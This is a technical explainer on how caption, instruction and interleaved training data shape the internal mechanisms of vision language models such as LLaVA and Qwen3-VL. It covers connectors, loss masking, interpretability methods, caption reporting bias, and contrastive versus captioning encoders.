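# How Training Data Shapes the Internal Mechanisms of Vision Language Models: Captions, Visual Instructions and Interleaved Documents

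## How vision language models are built, trained and examined

A vision language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input and produces text. People use VLMs to describe photographs, read charts and answer questions about videos. Most VLMs combine two existing networks, a vision encoder and a language model. The vision encoder turns an image into a list of vectors, and the language model predicts text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time.

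Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which parts of these networks carry information about the picture and how that information reaches the words of the answer. They often study one model at a time. *Mechanistic Interpretability Meets Vision Language Models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2025), a review from the blog track of the International Conference on Learning Representations, warns that a finding from one model may not transfer to another, because VLMs differ from one another much more than text-only language models do. They use different encoders and connect them to the language model through different components, and some developers update the encoder during training while others leave it alone. The training data may be image-caption pairs, visual instruction data (images with questions and the desired answers), or documents in which images and text alternate. Suharitdamrong,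 Alex and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Evolution of Disguised Visual Context inside the VLM*, similarly object that most analyses cover only one way of feeding images into the language model.

The review presents this as a possibility. Testing it requires some knowledge of how a model's parts fit together, what training rewards, and what interpretability methods can detect.

### One image through one model

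*Improved Baselines with Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA-1.5, which is a good model to examine because it is simple, its training data are public, and many interpretability studies use it.

The model first pads a picture to a square and resizes it to 336 × 336 pixels. Its vision encoder is CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to give matching images and captions similar vectors. CLIP divides the square into a 24 × 24 grid of 576 patches, each 14 × 14 pixels (*Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models*, 2026). Each pixel has three colour values, so each patch begins as 588 numbers. Every patch can exchange information with every other, so the vector for a patch of car door also reflects what surrounds the door. The encoder outputs 576 vectors of 1,024 numbers each.

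The vectors then pass through the connector, a small two-layer network. *X-LLaVA* (2024) reports that it widens each vector from 1,024 to 5,120 numbers, and 5,120 is the width of a word vector in the 13-billion-parameter version of the model. The connector adds no information about the picture. It only changes the vector's format so that the language model can take it where a word would normally go.

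These 576 visual tokens then enter the language backbone, a text model named Vicuna, together with the tokens of the user's question. If the question has 20 tokens, the picture takes up about 97% of the input. Every layer of the backbone updates the vector at each position by adding two terms to it:

$$h_i^{\,l} = h_i^{\,l-1} + a_i^{\,l} + f_i^{\,l}$$

Here $h_i^l$ is the vector at position $i$ after layer $l$. The term $a$ comes from attention, in which several "heads" gather information from other positions in parallel, and $f$ comes from a feed-forward network that processes each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. *From One-to-One to Many-to-Many* (2026) lists 32 layers for the backbone of the 7-billion-parameter version and 24 for the encoder. The backbone holds more than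 95% of that version's parameters.

Each position in the backbone can attend to earlier positions but not to later ones. When the image comes before the question, the vectors at the visual tokens are therefore the same whatever the user asks. The model has to select the relevant details at later positions, either in the question or where the answer begins.

Newer models vary the scheme. InternVL3.5-14B accepts a 448 × 448 image but merges each block of 2 × 2 tokens into one, which leaves 256 tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (Qwen, 2025) describes the same kind of merging with a variable number of tokens. Qwen3-VL also adds features from three intermediate levels of the encoder to the vectors of the backbone's first three layers, a change adapted from an earlier design, DeepStack. Models that share this design can use it differently. In *Interpreting DeepStack-Style Vision-Language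 Models*, Du, Nian and colleagues (2026) recoloured an object at only one of the points where image features enter the backbone. They found that answers followed the colour at the later entry points in the original DeepStack model, but the colour at the main entry point in Qwen3-VL.

### Cross-attention, and training on both from the start

Inserting visual tokens into the text sequence has become the dominant design, as Böhle, Royer and colleagues (2025) note in *CASA*. An older family uses cross-attention instead. Flamingo, a DeepMind model from 2022, kept its language model frozen (its weights did not change) and gained extra layers between the existing ones. In an extra layer the text positions query the image vectors $V$ and add what they retrieve:

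$$h \leftarrow h + \tanh(\alpha)\cdot \mathrm{CA}(h, V)$$

The number $\alpha$ is learned and starts at zero. Since tanh(0) = 0, the combined model behaves exactly like the text-only model at the start of training, and the image gains influence only as $\alpha$ moves away from zero.

In this design the image vectors do not occupy positions in the backbone's sequence, and the backbone does not refine them layer by layer. In the version that Böhle and colleagues formalise, a text token can attend only to the most recent image, and information about older images remains only in the text positions. Suharitdamrong and colleagues trained three variants on identical data with the same encoder: insertion, gated cross-attention, and a hybrid that feeds image vectors into the backbone's existing attention. With insertion, the visual vectors changed gradually from layer to layer. In the other two variants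 they changed abruptly, because a separate connector supplied new ones at each layer. An interpretability claim such as "visual tokens become more word-like as they pass through the backbone" therefore has no direct counterpart in a cross-attention model.

The two groups disagree about how much cross-attention lowers accuracy. Suharitdamrong and colleagues' gated version scored far below insertion, whereas Böhle and colleagues' plain version came within a few percent of insertion on most benchmarks when both were trained identically. Each group held its own data fixed across designs, so the size of the gap seems to depend on the details of the cross-attention layers or on the rest of the training setup.

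Both families start from a finished language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) reports a shift in the field towards "early fusion", in which developers train on images and text together from the start, and lists Llama 4, Gemini and Kimi K2.5 among the examples. There is some evidence that this works better. In *Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (2025), early-fusion models of about 1.6 billion parameters beat late-fusion models of similar size at every image resolution in the comparison. However, early fusion makes the effect of data harder to study. Researchers can compare the backbone of a model like LLaVA before and after it was trained on images, but an early-fusion model has no earlier text-only version to compare with.

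### What the loss counts

VLMs of the LLaVA type learn by predicting the next token. The training loss, the number that training drives down, is

$$L = -\sum_t m_t \,\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, V_{<t})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it and $V_{<t}$ the images before it. The mask $m_t$ is 1 for text tokens that count towards the loss and 0 for everything else. If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.5, that token adds 0.69 to the loss; at a probability of 0.01 it adds 4.6.

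Visual tokens always have a loss mask of 0, so *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (2026) describes the loss of LLaVA-style models as text-only. The training data doesn't specify what a visual token should contain. A visual token's vector changes during training only because later words that count toward the loss depend on it through attention.

The formula also puts a limit on what an image can teach. For an ideal predictor, the average amount by which the images lower the loss at position $t$ is

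$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, V_{<t}) - \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right]$$

which is the information about the next token that the images contain and the earlier text does not. A visual detail that never helps to predict a scored word earns nothing. Neither does one that the text has already given away.

Loss weights need not be only 0 or 1. Qwen moved from a per-sample loss to a square-root-normalised per-token loss. Usually, such a scheme gives each token in an answer of $n$ scored tokens a weight of $1/\sqrt{n}$. A 100-token answer then counts ten times as much as a one-token answer. It would count a hundred times as much under a plain per-token sum, and the same under a per-sample average.

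### The same photograph in three formats

*Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023), which introduced the original LLaVA, includes a photograph of people packing luggage into a black SUV in an underground garage. The examples below show how this photograph might appear in each of the three kinds of data. Their wording is invented, and bold type marks the scored text.

| Format | Sequence in order | Words scored |
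|---|---|---|
| Caption pair | *(photo)* **People are loading suitcases into a black SUV in an underground garage.** | 12 of 12 |
| Dialogue | *(photo)* What kind of vehicle is this? **A black SUV.** What problem do these people have? **More luggage than the car seems able to hold.** | 12 of 24 |
| Web page | **We were leaving for the coast at six.** *(photo)* **An hour later we were still in the garage, and nobody would give up a suitcase.** | 24 of 24 |

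Nearly every content word in the caption is hard to predict without the photograph. Training the model to predict "suitcases", "black", "SUV" and "garage" therefore favors visual tokens that carry those details. The model also has to predict which details the caption writer chose to mention, because no question specifies them.

The dialogue has the same number of scored words, but none of them are in the questions, because Liu and colleagues compute the loss only on the answers and the markers that end them. The model is therefore not trained to predict the word "vehicle" in the first question, but it can use the word to identify which part of the photograph matters. The photograph then has to supply only the vehicle's colour and type. The second answer requires a judgement about the whole scene, and the model can also draw on the first question and answer.

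If every text token on the web page counts towards the training loss, as in ordinary language-model training, the model is trained to predict all 24 words. The first eight come before the photograph, so the image cannot help the model predict them. Of the sixteen that follow, the image makes "garage" and "suitcase" easier to predict, but "Nobody would give up" is about a quarrel that the camera did not record. The text never mentions the car's colour or type, so training on this page does not directly reward the model for representing either. If the blogger had put the same photograph at the end, it could not have helped the model predict any of the words.

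The difference between caption and dialogue formats can be small. For their first training stage, Liu and colleagues turned image-caption pairs into one-turn dialogues by adding a request for a brief description, but still scored the model only on the original caption.

### Stages of training

Developers usually train on these kinds of data in stages, changing which weights they update from one stage to the next. Training often starts with connector alignment, in which the encoder and the backbone stay frozen while the connector learns, mostly from captions, to produce vectors that the backbone can use. Broader pre-training on a large mixture of data may follow, and then instruction tuning. LLaVA's training skips the broader pre-training, whereas most of the effort in training Qwen3-VL goes into that stage.

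| Model and stage | Data | Weights updated |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA, alignment | 595,000 image-caption pairs | Connector |
| LLaVA, instruction tuning | 158,000 conversations, descriptions and reasoning answers | Connector and backbone |
| Qwen3-VL, alignment | 67 billion tokens of captions, visual knowledge and text in images | Connector |
| Qwen3-VL, multimodal pre-training | About 1 trillion tokens, now with interleaved documents, question answering and plain text | All |
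| Qwen3-VL, long-context pre-training | About 1 trillion tokens, with more plain text, video and agent data | All |
| Qwen3-VL, ultra-long-context adaptation | 100 billion tokens, mainly long videos and documents | All |

After these stages, Qwen adds supervised tuning on long worked solutions, distillation from stronger models, and reinforcement learning. LLaVA-1.5 stays close to the original LLaVA recipe, using 558,000 image-text pairs for alignment and 665,000 instruction samples. Liu and colleagues report that training on eight A100 processors took about 6 hours for the first stage and 20 for the second, which helps explain why academic groups adopted it. Qwen's recipe uses several orders of magnitude more data than LLaVA-1.5's and, unlike LLaVA-1.5's, updates the vision encoder.

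*From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), a textbook-style account, attributes most of LLaVA's multimodal behaviour to visual instruction tuning rather than to its architecture. That may be right, but LLaVA's two training stages cannot establish that the instruction data are the cause, because the second stage both replaces captions with instructions and unfreezes the backbone's weights. Either change, or both together, could explain any difference in how the backbone processes images afterwards. A cleaner test would compare two models with the same weights unfrozen, one trained further on captions and the other on instruction data.

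### How researchers look inside

Interpretability methods divide roughly into those that read a model's internal vectors and those that change them. Most came from work on text-only models.

In probing, a researcher trains a simple classifier on the vectors from one layer to predict some property, such as whether the car in a photograph is black. High accuracy shows that the classifier can read the information from that layer, but not that the model uses it. If accuracy is low, the layer may still contain the information in a form too complex for the classifier to read. Lin, Basu and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* that probes also need labelled data and fresh training for each model, which makes comparing many VLMs laborious.

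The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the model's output matrix to a vector from an intermediate layer and lists the resulting words. Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, applied it to the visual tokens of LLaVA-1.5 for 170 photographs. In the best layer for each photograph, an average of 23.7% of the patches covering an object decoded to the right word for it. This surprised them because the model had not been trained to predict words at those positions. The lens can show that a vector lies close to a word in the model's output vocabulary, but a vector that decodes to nonsense may still carry visual information in another form. The choice of reference vocabulary also matters, and *LatentLens* (2026) describes a variant that compares visual tokens with the backbone's input word vectors instead.

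Activation patching tests whether an internal activation causally affects a model's answer. The researcher runs the model on two inputs, such as the garage photograph and a copy with noise over the car, then copies an activation from one run into the other and checks whether the answer changes. If copying a clean activation into the noisy run restores "SUV", that activation is sufficient to repair the error. The clean activation is necessary if replacing it with the noisy one destroys the correct answer. These findings apply only to that pair of inputs and that kind of damage. A null result is weak evidence when many components contribute to the same function. *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that removing single attention heads from LLaVA-1.5-7B made no significant difference for most samples, and suggests that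 this is because information flows from image to text through many heads at once. Identifying a circuit also takes more than listing important components, because a circuit is a set of parts with known connections that together carry out a computation. In 2025, Lin and colleagues still considered extracting circuits from multimodal models an open problem.

Attention knockout blocks a route instead of replacing a value. The researcher stops chosen positions from attending to chosen earlier ones by setting those attention weights to zero across a band of layers. Using 100 hand-picked questions, Neo and colleagues blocked the path from an object's visual tokens, and those right next to them, to the final position of the prompt. Blocking it in layers 1 to 10 did not change accuracy. Blocking it in layers 15 to 24 cut accuracy to 82% of its normal level, and blocking it in all layers cut it to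 67%. The direct route therefore matters, mostly in the later half of the network. But the model could still answer many questions some other way, perhaps through the tokens of the question or from the rest of the scene, and researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with knockout alone.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for the units in which a model stores information, without a list of properties drawn up in advance. An SAE is a second, smaller network that rewrites an activation $z$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Its training balances two aims, accurate reconstruction and few active directions:

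$$\lVert z - \hat z \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert s \rVert_1$$

where $\hat z$ is the reconstruction, $s$ lists how strongly each direction is active, and $\lambda$ sets the price of activity. Some directions turn out to match recognisable concepts, which makes the method good for discovery. Whether the model relies on such a direction takes a separate intervention to find out, and the dictionary depends on the activations that the researcher collected for it. Two SAEs trained on two VLMs also produce two dictionaries with no built-in correspondence, so a feature missing from the second may be absent from that model or may just be divided up differently. Crosscoders, a variant that learns one dictionary for several models together, are an attempt to get round this.

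## What image captions teach and leave out

Developers of most VLMs use image-caption pairs at two stages, first to train the vision encoder and later, with more pairs, to teach the combined model to turn pictures into text. At both stages, what training rewards depends on what the caption writers chose to mention.

### Where captions come from

The largest collections come from web pages. Many pages include alt-text, a short description that stands in for an image when a visitor cannot see it. Developers crawl images together with their alt-text and then filter the pairs. *Image Captioners Are Scalable Vision Learners Too* (Tschannen, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) started from WebLI, a collection of 10 billion images with 12 billion alt-texts in many languages. Keeping only pairs from English-language websites and filtering them by their text left 1 billion pairs. LAION-400M, a public collection,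 instead used an existing CLIP model to score how well each text matched its image. That kind of filter can pass on the older model's weaknesses, since an accurate caption may score badly if it describes something CLIP represents poorly.

Annotators write cleaner captions, but usually short ones. Captions in COCO, a widely used crowdsourced dataset, average 11 words, according to *Molmo and PixMo* (Deitke, Clark and colleagues, 2024). People asked to type more tend to describe only a few prominent objects, so Deitke and colleagues had annotators talk about each image for at least 60 to 90 seconds, with seven questions to answer. A text-only language model then cleaned up the transcripts. The resulting dataset, PixMo-Cap, covers 712,000 images with captions averaging 196 words.

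Models now write many captions too. *HQ-CLIP* (2025) describes 150 million pairs with text about four times as long as the original web captions, and the synthetic captions in *Role-SynthCLIP* (2025) average more than 90 words. In *OpenVision 2*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) used a LLaVA model built on Llama 3 to recaption DataComp-1B, a web collection. They gave the model the original alt-text along with each image, which helps keep the new caption grounded. Model-written captions can still be wrong, and *Aligning Forest and Trees in Images & Long Captions* (2026) warns of hallucinated details in the synthetic captions it uses.

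### Two ways to train on a pair

Contrastive training, the method behind CLIP, teaches a vision encoder and a separate text encoder to match images with captions. Each encoder turns its input into a single vector of length 1. For a batch of $N$ pairs with image vectors $x_i$ and caption vectors $y_i$, the loss is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_j}}+\log\frac{e^{\tau x_i\cdot y_i}}{\sum_j e^{\tau x_j\cdot y_i}}\right]$$

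The left-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right caption for image $i$ from all the captions in the batch. The right-hand fraction is the probability of picking the right image for caption $i$ from all the images in the batch. The learned number $\tau$ sets how strongly a small difference in similarity affects these probabilities. Batches are large. For example, Tschannen and colleagues trained their contrastive models with about 8,000 or 16,000 pairs per batch. After training, VLM developers usually keep the vision encoder and discard the text encoder.

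Next-token captioning uses the loss from the previous section, with the caption as the scored text. Deitke and colleagues trained all the weights of their Molmo models this way on PixMo-Cap before any instruction tuning. In 90% of the examples, the prompt also gave a hint about the caption's length. The image does not determine how much an annotator wrote, and the hint removes part of that uncertainty. Adding the hint raised average accuracy on eleven benchmarks from 76.2% to 76.9%.

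A captioning model has to predict every word of a caption, including words that a contrastive model can ignore because they don't help it pick that caption out of the batch.

### Two dogs or three

Suppose half the photographs in a dataset show two dogs on a beach and the other half show three, but the photographs are otherwise identical. Every caption reads "Dogs on a beach". A captioning model that encodes the number of dogs predicts these words no better than one that does not, so the loss does not favor encoding it.

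The contrastive loss can even discourage the image encoder from encoding the number of dogs. If a batch contains two photographs that show different numbers of dogs but have captions with identical vectors, the model must give each caption a probability of 0.5 when it chooses between them. The loss is then log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the image vectors are. The model also has to choose a photograph for each caption, and the average loss is again lowest, at 0.69, when both photographs get a probability of 0.5. If the number of dogs moves one photograph closer to the caption, so that the probabilities become 0.9 and 0.1, this average rises to 1.20. The encoder can avoid the increase by leaving out the number, or by storing it in a direction that does not affect similarity to captions.

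Now suppose that one caption in ten gives the correct number. A captioning model that cannot count knows that a number word comes first 10% of the time, and has to split that probability between "two" and "three", giving each 0.05. A model that can count gives the full 0.1 to the right word. On a caption with a number, counting therefore saves

$$-\log 0.05 - (-\log 0.1) = \log 2 \approx 0.69$$

and over all captions it saves an average of 0.069. That is a tenth of what it would save if every caption gave the number. An ideal learner with unlimited data would take even this small gain. A real model has limited capacity and training time, and can often lower its loss faster by learning something that captions mention more often.

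Under the contrastive loss, the benefit of learning a detail also depends on the rest of the batch. If "Two dogs on a beach" and "Three dogs on a beach" appear together, counting can reduce the loss for choosing between them from 0.69 to almost zero. If all the other photographs show kitchens and buses, the word "dogs" is enough to find the right caption, and counting barely reduces the loss. Some researchers therefore add "hard negatives", wrong captions that differ from the right one in a single detail.

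A model may still encode a detail that the loss does not reward. For example, an encoder that marks which patches contain dogs has recorded most of what a later network needs to count the dogs. The calculation shows which details the caption loss rewards, but finding out what the model represents takes experiments.

### What missing words do to the encoder

*Two Effects, One Trigger* (Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2024) linked missing caption content to two known oddities of contrastive models. The first is the modality gap, in which image vectors and caption vectors occupy separate regions of the space they are supposed to share. The second is object bias, in which the similarity between two images depends mostly on whether they show the same object, and much less on whether they share an attribute such as colour.

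Their explanation is an information imbalance. An image contains far more than its caption mentions, and the image encoder has no information about which details the caption will include. It does best by giving the most weight to what captions nearly always name, usually the main object. The missing information also limits how close an image's vector can get to its own caption's vector. Training can then lower the loss further mainly by pushing image vectors away from those of the wrong captions, which drives the image and caption vectors apart as groups.

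Schrodi and colleagues built a dataset of handwritten digits to test how the completeness of captions affects a model. The digits vary in five attributes, including thickness, size and colour. The images stayed the same while the captions named more or fewer attributes, always including the digit. When the captions named more attributes, the modality gap and the object bias shrank and accuracy rose. When the captions always named another attribute, such as colour, rather than the digit, the model became biased towards that attribute.

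The bias towards objects seems to depend on how likely a caption is to name something when it is in the picture. How often a word occurs in the whole dataset does not explain the bias, because attribute words outnumber object words in LAION-2B, a collection of about two billion image-text pairs from the web, yet most models trained on web data still favour objects. Something else may also contribute, since the bias towards digits fell but did not disappear in a version of the digit experiment where every caption named every factor. On a scale where zero means no bias, it was between 0.14 and 0.22, compared with 0.34 to 0.41 when captions named attributes least often.

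Schrodi and colleagues repeated the test on CC12M, a set of web images with captions. They trained one CLIP model on full captions, one on a randomly chosen half of each caption and one on a quarter. The gap was smaller with fuller captions, and retrieval (finding the right caption for an image) was clearly better with full captions than with half. To test whether the gap comes instead from the random starting weights or from the contrastive loss itself, they gave two image encoders the same starting weights and trained them to match identical copies of photographs. The gap after training was 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. It grew to 0.149 when they randomly cropped one copy half of the time, which left it with less information than the other. In this setting, missing information therefore produces a much larger gap than the loss alone.

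A model with a large gap can still perform well. Across 98 existing models, those with a larger gap did slightly better on average, probably because bigger models tend to have both larger gaps and higher accuracy. Among models trained on the same data, a larger gap mostly went with worse performance, but few of these correlations were statistically significant. Removing the few dimensions that separate images from text closed the gap but made performance worse. Models with less object bias were not reliably better at recognising attributes. The gap and the bias are therefore better evidence about a model's training captions than about its abilities.

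These measurements also concern the single summary vector that the contrastive loss compares with a caption. A LLaVA-type VLM instead reads the encoder's patch vectors, which may retain details the summary has lost.

### What people leave unsaid

The digit experiments removed words on purpose, but people writing ordinary captions also leave out information they have no reason to include, which researchers call reporting bias. Someone posting a photograph writes "at the game today!" without saying how many people are in the crowd. In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) looked for four kinds of information that people tend to omit: spatial relations, counts, negations and what happened before or after the picture. They searched several datasets for keywords, then checked 100 matches of each kind by hand to estimate the percentage of all texts that really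 used them to describe something visible.

| Data | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B (web alt-text) | 0.1 | 1.7 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| COCO (crowdsourced captions) | 3.7 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| LLaVA-1.5 training data | 4.7 | 6.0 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| Molmo training data | 2.2 | 16.8 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION captions. If captions gave the number of dogs only as often as LAION captions give any count, the average saving in the beach example would fall from 0.069 to 0.012.

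Kamath and colleagues then tested models on multiple-choice questions about these four skills. CLIP models trained on LAION scored between 26% and 31% on spatial relations, where guessing gives 25%, and between 52% and 59% on before-and-after questions, where guessing gives 50%. On negation they scored 11% to 13%, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they tended to ignore the word "not" and choose an attribute that the object did have. They did much better on counting, at 43% to 64% against 11% for guessing. This fits the higher share of counts in LAION, although the images in the counting questions also came from LAION.

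The CLIP results understate what the images' patch vectors contain. LLaVA-1.5 keeps its CLIP encoder frozen, yet its 13-billion-parameter version scored 62% on the spatial questions. The 7-billion version, with the same encoder and training data, scored 38%. The encoder's output must have contained the spatial information for the larger language model to use it, even if CLIP's own matching score (measured here on similar models trained on LAION) barely reflects it. Probing the encoder and testing caption matching could therefore give opposite answers about whether CLIP represents spatial relations.

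More data of the same kind did not help much. Kamath and colleagues compared 32 CLIP models of different sizes, trained on 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. Spatial and temporal performance did not improve with scale, negation improved very slightly, and counting improved so slowly that reaching human accuracy would take several orders of magnitude more compute. Adding captions translated from other languages raised the negation score from 11.5% to 15.5%, still below chance, and lowered the scores on the other three skills.

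Annotators included more of these details when the instructions asked for them. Kamath and colleagues had people caption the same 100 COCO images under four sets of instructions. With the original COCO instructions, 23 captions contained a count and 2 a negation. With PixMo's instructions, which ask for the number and position of objects, the figures were 43 and 12. With new instructions that asked for all four kinds of information, 39 captions contained a count, 52 a negation and 44 a temporal statement, compared with 2 temporal statements under COCO's instructions and 1 under PixMo's. This is strong evidence that people omit these details by habit and could easily supply them.

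It is less certain whether such captions would fix the models, because Kamath and colleagues didn't train a model on them. They instead fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5-13B on 26,000 examples, 39% of which involved counting. Counting accuracy rose from 49.8% to 54.4%, compared with 50.7% after the same amount of ordinary LLaVA data. The extra examples were questions about numbers from the TallyQA dataset, so the experiment shows that more counting data helps a little, but not how much counts in captions would help.

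### Longer captions

If the trouble is missing information, longer captions are an obvious remedy, and they work well for retrieval. At equal dataset size, the *HQ-CLIP* model beat one trained on DFN, a filtered web collection, by 8.6 percentage points on COCO and 11.7 on Flickr30K, another set of captioned photographs. With 150 million pairs, it even slightly outscored the model trained on DFN's 2 billion pairs, at 52.5% against 51.9% on COCO. But HQ-CLIP also changes the training method, so the gains may not come from the captions alone. *A Paragraph is Worth a Thousand Captions* (2026) raises the same objection to several earlier long-caption models, so it keeps the vision encoder frozen and changes only the text.

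A contrastive model may also fail to use much of a long caption. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, and *Long Story Short* (2025) notes that CLIP-style models often make effective use of only the first 20 to 30. Later models accept up to 248 tokens, but *CLIP Is Shortsighted* (2026) still finds that the position of information within long captions biases what models learn from them. According to *β-CLIP* (2025), earlier work found that training on long captions improved retrieval with long texts but worsened it with short ones.

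Deitke and colleagues tested richer captions in a full VLM by training versions of their 7-billion-parameter Molmo model on different captions. They gave the captions each version wrote an F1 score, which rises with true details and falls with false ones, and measured each version's average accuracy on eleven benchmarks after fine-tuning.

| Caption data | Caption F1 | Benchmark average |
|---|---|---|
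| No PixMo captions | – | 74.9 |
| ShareGPT4V and 4o captions, 158,000 images | 36.3 | 74.9 |
| PixMo captions, 178,000 images | 51.6 | 76.3 |
| PixMo captions, 712,000 images | 54.1 | 76.9 |
| GPT-4o captions on the PixMo images | 52.9 | 77.5 |

Detailed captions helped, but the benchmark gain was only 2 points. Captions made from human speech worked about as well as GPT-4o captions of the same images, while the smaller ShareGPT set, also written by GPT models, brought no benchmark gain. Deitke and colleagues attribute the difference to better GPT models and the variety of the PixMo images. An extra training stage on LAION pairs did not change the benchmark average.

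Making captions longer also doesn't add the kinds of information that people wouldn't think to include. When Kamath and colleagues had annotators write longer captions without asking for anything specific, the captions contained more of the kinds of detail already found in short captions, but no more of the others. Model-written captions can also be inaccurate. In the LLaVA-1.5 data, 12.4% of texts contained a counting keyword but only about 6% gave a real count, and many of the rest were mistakes by GPT-4. A wrong count is worse than none because it trains the model to predict a number that does not match the image.

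Molmo counts well. The better of its 7-billion-parameter versions scored 84% on Kamath and colleagues' test, compared with 49% for LLaVA-1.5-13B. Molmo's captions may be part of the reason, but its developers also trained it on 2.3 million examples of pointing at objects, and it counted more accurately when asked to point first. Comparing the two finished models cannot separate the effect of the captions from that of the pointing data.

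### Training the encoder to write captions

Another proposed fix keeps the captions but changes the loss. Tschannen and colleagues trained one vision encoder contrastively and another by captioning, using the same billion web pairs and nearly the same compute. In their captioning setup, called Cap, the encoder passes its vectors to a text decoder that predicts the alt-text word by word. The encoder learns most from the early words of a caption, because the decoder can often predict later words from earlier ones.

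A variant named CapPa addresses this by making the decoder predict all the words at once from the image alone in 75% of the training examples. For these examples, the loss from the previous section uses $p(x_t \mid V)$ instead of $p(x_t \mid x_{<t}, V)$, so the decoder has only the image to help it predict words that the earlier text would have made easy to guess.

To compare the encoders, Tschannen and colleagues froze them and trained a new decoder on top. With the larger encoder, CapPa scored 70.9% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, against 68.5% for contrastive training. On questions about text in images, it scored 65.6% against 61.3%. Object classification was almost equal, with CapPa at 84.4% and contrastive training at 84.7%. The captioning models did far better on SugarCrepe, which asks a model to choose between a correct caption and a subtly altered one. When the alteration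 swapped two words or phrases, Cap chose correctly 84% of the time and the contrastive model 63%. But the SugarCrepe test used the decoder that had trained alongside the encoder, so an unknown share of the advantage may come from the decoder's sensitivity to word order rather than from the image representation.

On one word-order test in ARO, an older benchmark, a decoder that never saw the images scored 98.8%, against 99.1% for Cap. The altered captions were unlikely sentences, which a language model can reject without the image, so a high score on this test doesn't show that a model used the image. Guessing without the image does not work on SugarCrepe.

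Liu and colleagues combined the two repairs in OpenVision 2, which trains its encoder only on predicting synthetic captions. The original OpenVision also used synthetic captions but added a contrastive loss. Dropping that loss cut training time for one model size from 83 to 57 hours, and the resulting VLMs had similar accuracy on most benchmarks. Chart-reading accuracy fell from 68.0% to 62.3% in one comparison, but did not fall with a larger encoder. The better choice of loss may depend on the task and on what the text describes. In a study of chest X-rays, *Does Vision-Language Pretraining Granularity Matter?* (2026), captioning beat contrastive training on most tasks when the text covered the whole image, but the ranking changed with the scale of the image regions involved.

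These differences can also fade with later training. In *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*, Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) pre-trained encoders on web alt-text data using contrastive training, Cap, CapPa or a self-supervised method that uses no captions. They then trained each encoder together with a language model on detailed captions written by a Qwen model, and compared the results with an encoder that had no pre-training. With total compute fixed and up to 15% of it used for pre-training, all five encoders did about equally well on visual question answering. Extra pre-training improved object recognition but not visual question answering, even when Brown and colleagues did not count its compute toward the total.

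Deitke and colleagues had found something similar in Molmo, where DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without any text, averaged 75.6% against 76.9% for CLIP. In both cases the encoder kept learning from detailed captions after it was connected to the language model. A frozen encoder cannot learn what its original captions left out.

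## Connecting images to a language model that is kept frozen

Developers can freeze both the vision encoder and the language model and train only the connector. If the resulting VLM answers "dogs" to a photograph of dogs, its language model produces that answer using computations it had already learned from text.

Training still uses the next-token loss, but it can lower that loss only by changing the connector's visual tokens. The connector can output any point in the space, not just the fixed set of word vectors, and nothing in the loss moves the token for an image patch showing a dog towards the vector for the word "dog".

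There are therefore two possible explanations for how a frozen language model can use images. The connector may produce vectors that the model processes much as it processes words, or it may produce unusual vectors that lead to the right output through computations the model never uses for text.

### What a single linear layer can carry across

In *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, Merullo, Castricato and colleagues (2022) used only one linear layer to connect a frozen image encoder to GPT-J, a frozen language model with 6 billion parameters. They trained the layer on CC3M, which contains about 3 million web images with captions. With BEiT as the encoder, the layer multiplies each image vector by a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix. This matrix has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% as many as GPT-J.

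The encoders differed in how much language their training involved. BEiT learned to predict hidden parts of images, without any text. NF-ResNet learned to sort images into named categories, and CLIP learned from captions. The caption score below, CIDEr-D, is higher when a caption uses informative words that people also used for the same image. In the question-answering test, the model first received four worked examples.

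| Encoder | COCO caption score | Questions answered correctly | Animals named correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (text only) | – | 37.0% | – |
| NF-ResNet, untrained | 4.8 | 37.4% | 0.4% |
| BEiT | 22.3 | 31.7% | 13% |
| NF-ResNet | 36.2 | 39.2% | 43% |
| CLIP | 54.9 | 40.3% | 59% |

The captioning results are strong evidence that a linear map can carry image content into a text-only model. With CLIP as the image encoder, the frozen model scored 54.9, compared with 47.5 for Merullo and colleagues' own version of MAGMA, which also trains the encoder and some layers added to the backbone.

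The question-answering results are much weaker. With four examples, giving GPT-J the image through CLIP raised accuracy by only about 3 percentage points over answering from the question alone. Without examples, the gain was larger, from 20.6% to 33.3%. A correct detail in a caption can also come from the language model rather than the image. If GPT-J identifies a beach, it may mention a sandcastle because text about beaches often does.

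BEiT's mistakes suggest that the image encoder limits what information reaches the language model. When its captions named the wrong animal, that animal shared an average of 62% of the right one's listed properties, such as having claws or stripes, compared with 68% for NF-ResNet and 59% for CLIP. The language model could apparently get "small furry animal" from BEiT's vectors, but often not "squirrel". Classifiers trained directly on those vectors also recovered fine categories less well than with the other encoders, so the linear layer probably didn't lose them. Training BEiT further on image classification raised its caption score from 22.3 to 51.0, without any change to GPT-J.

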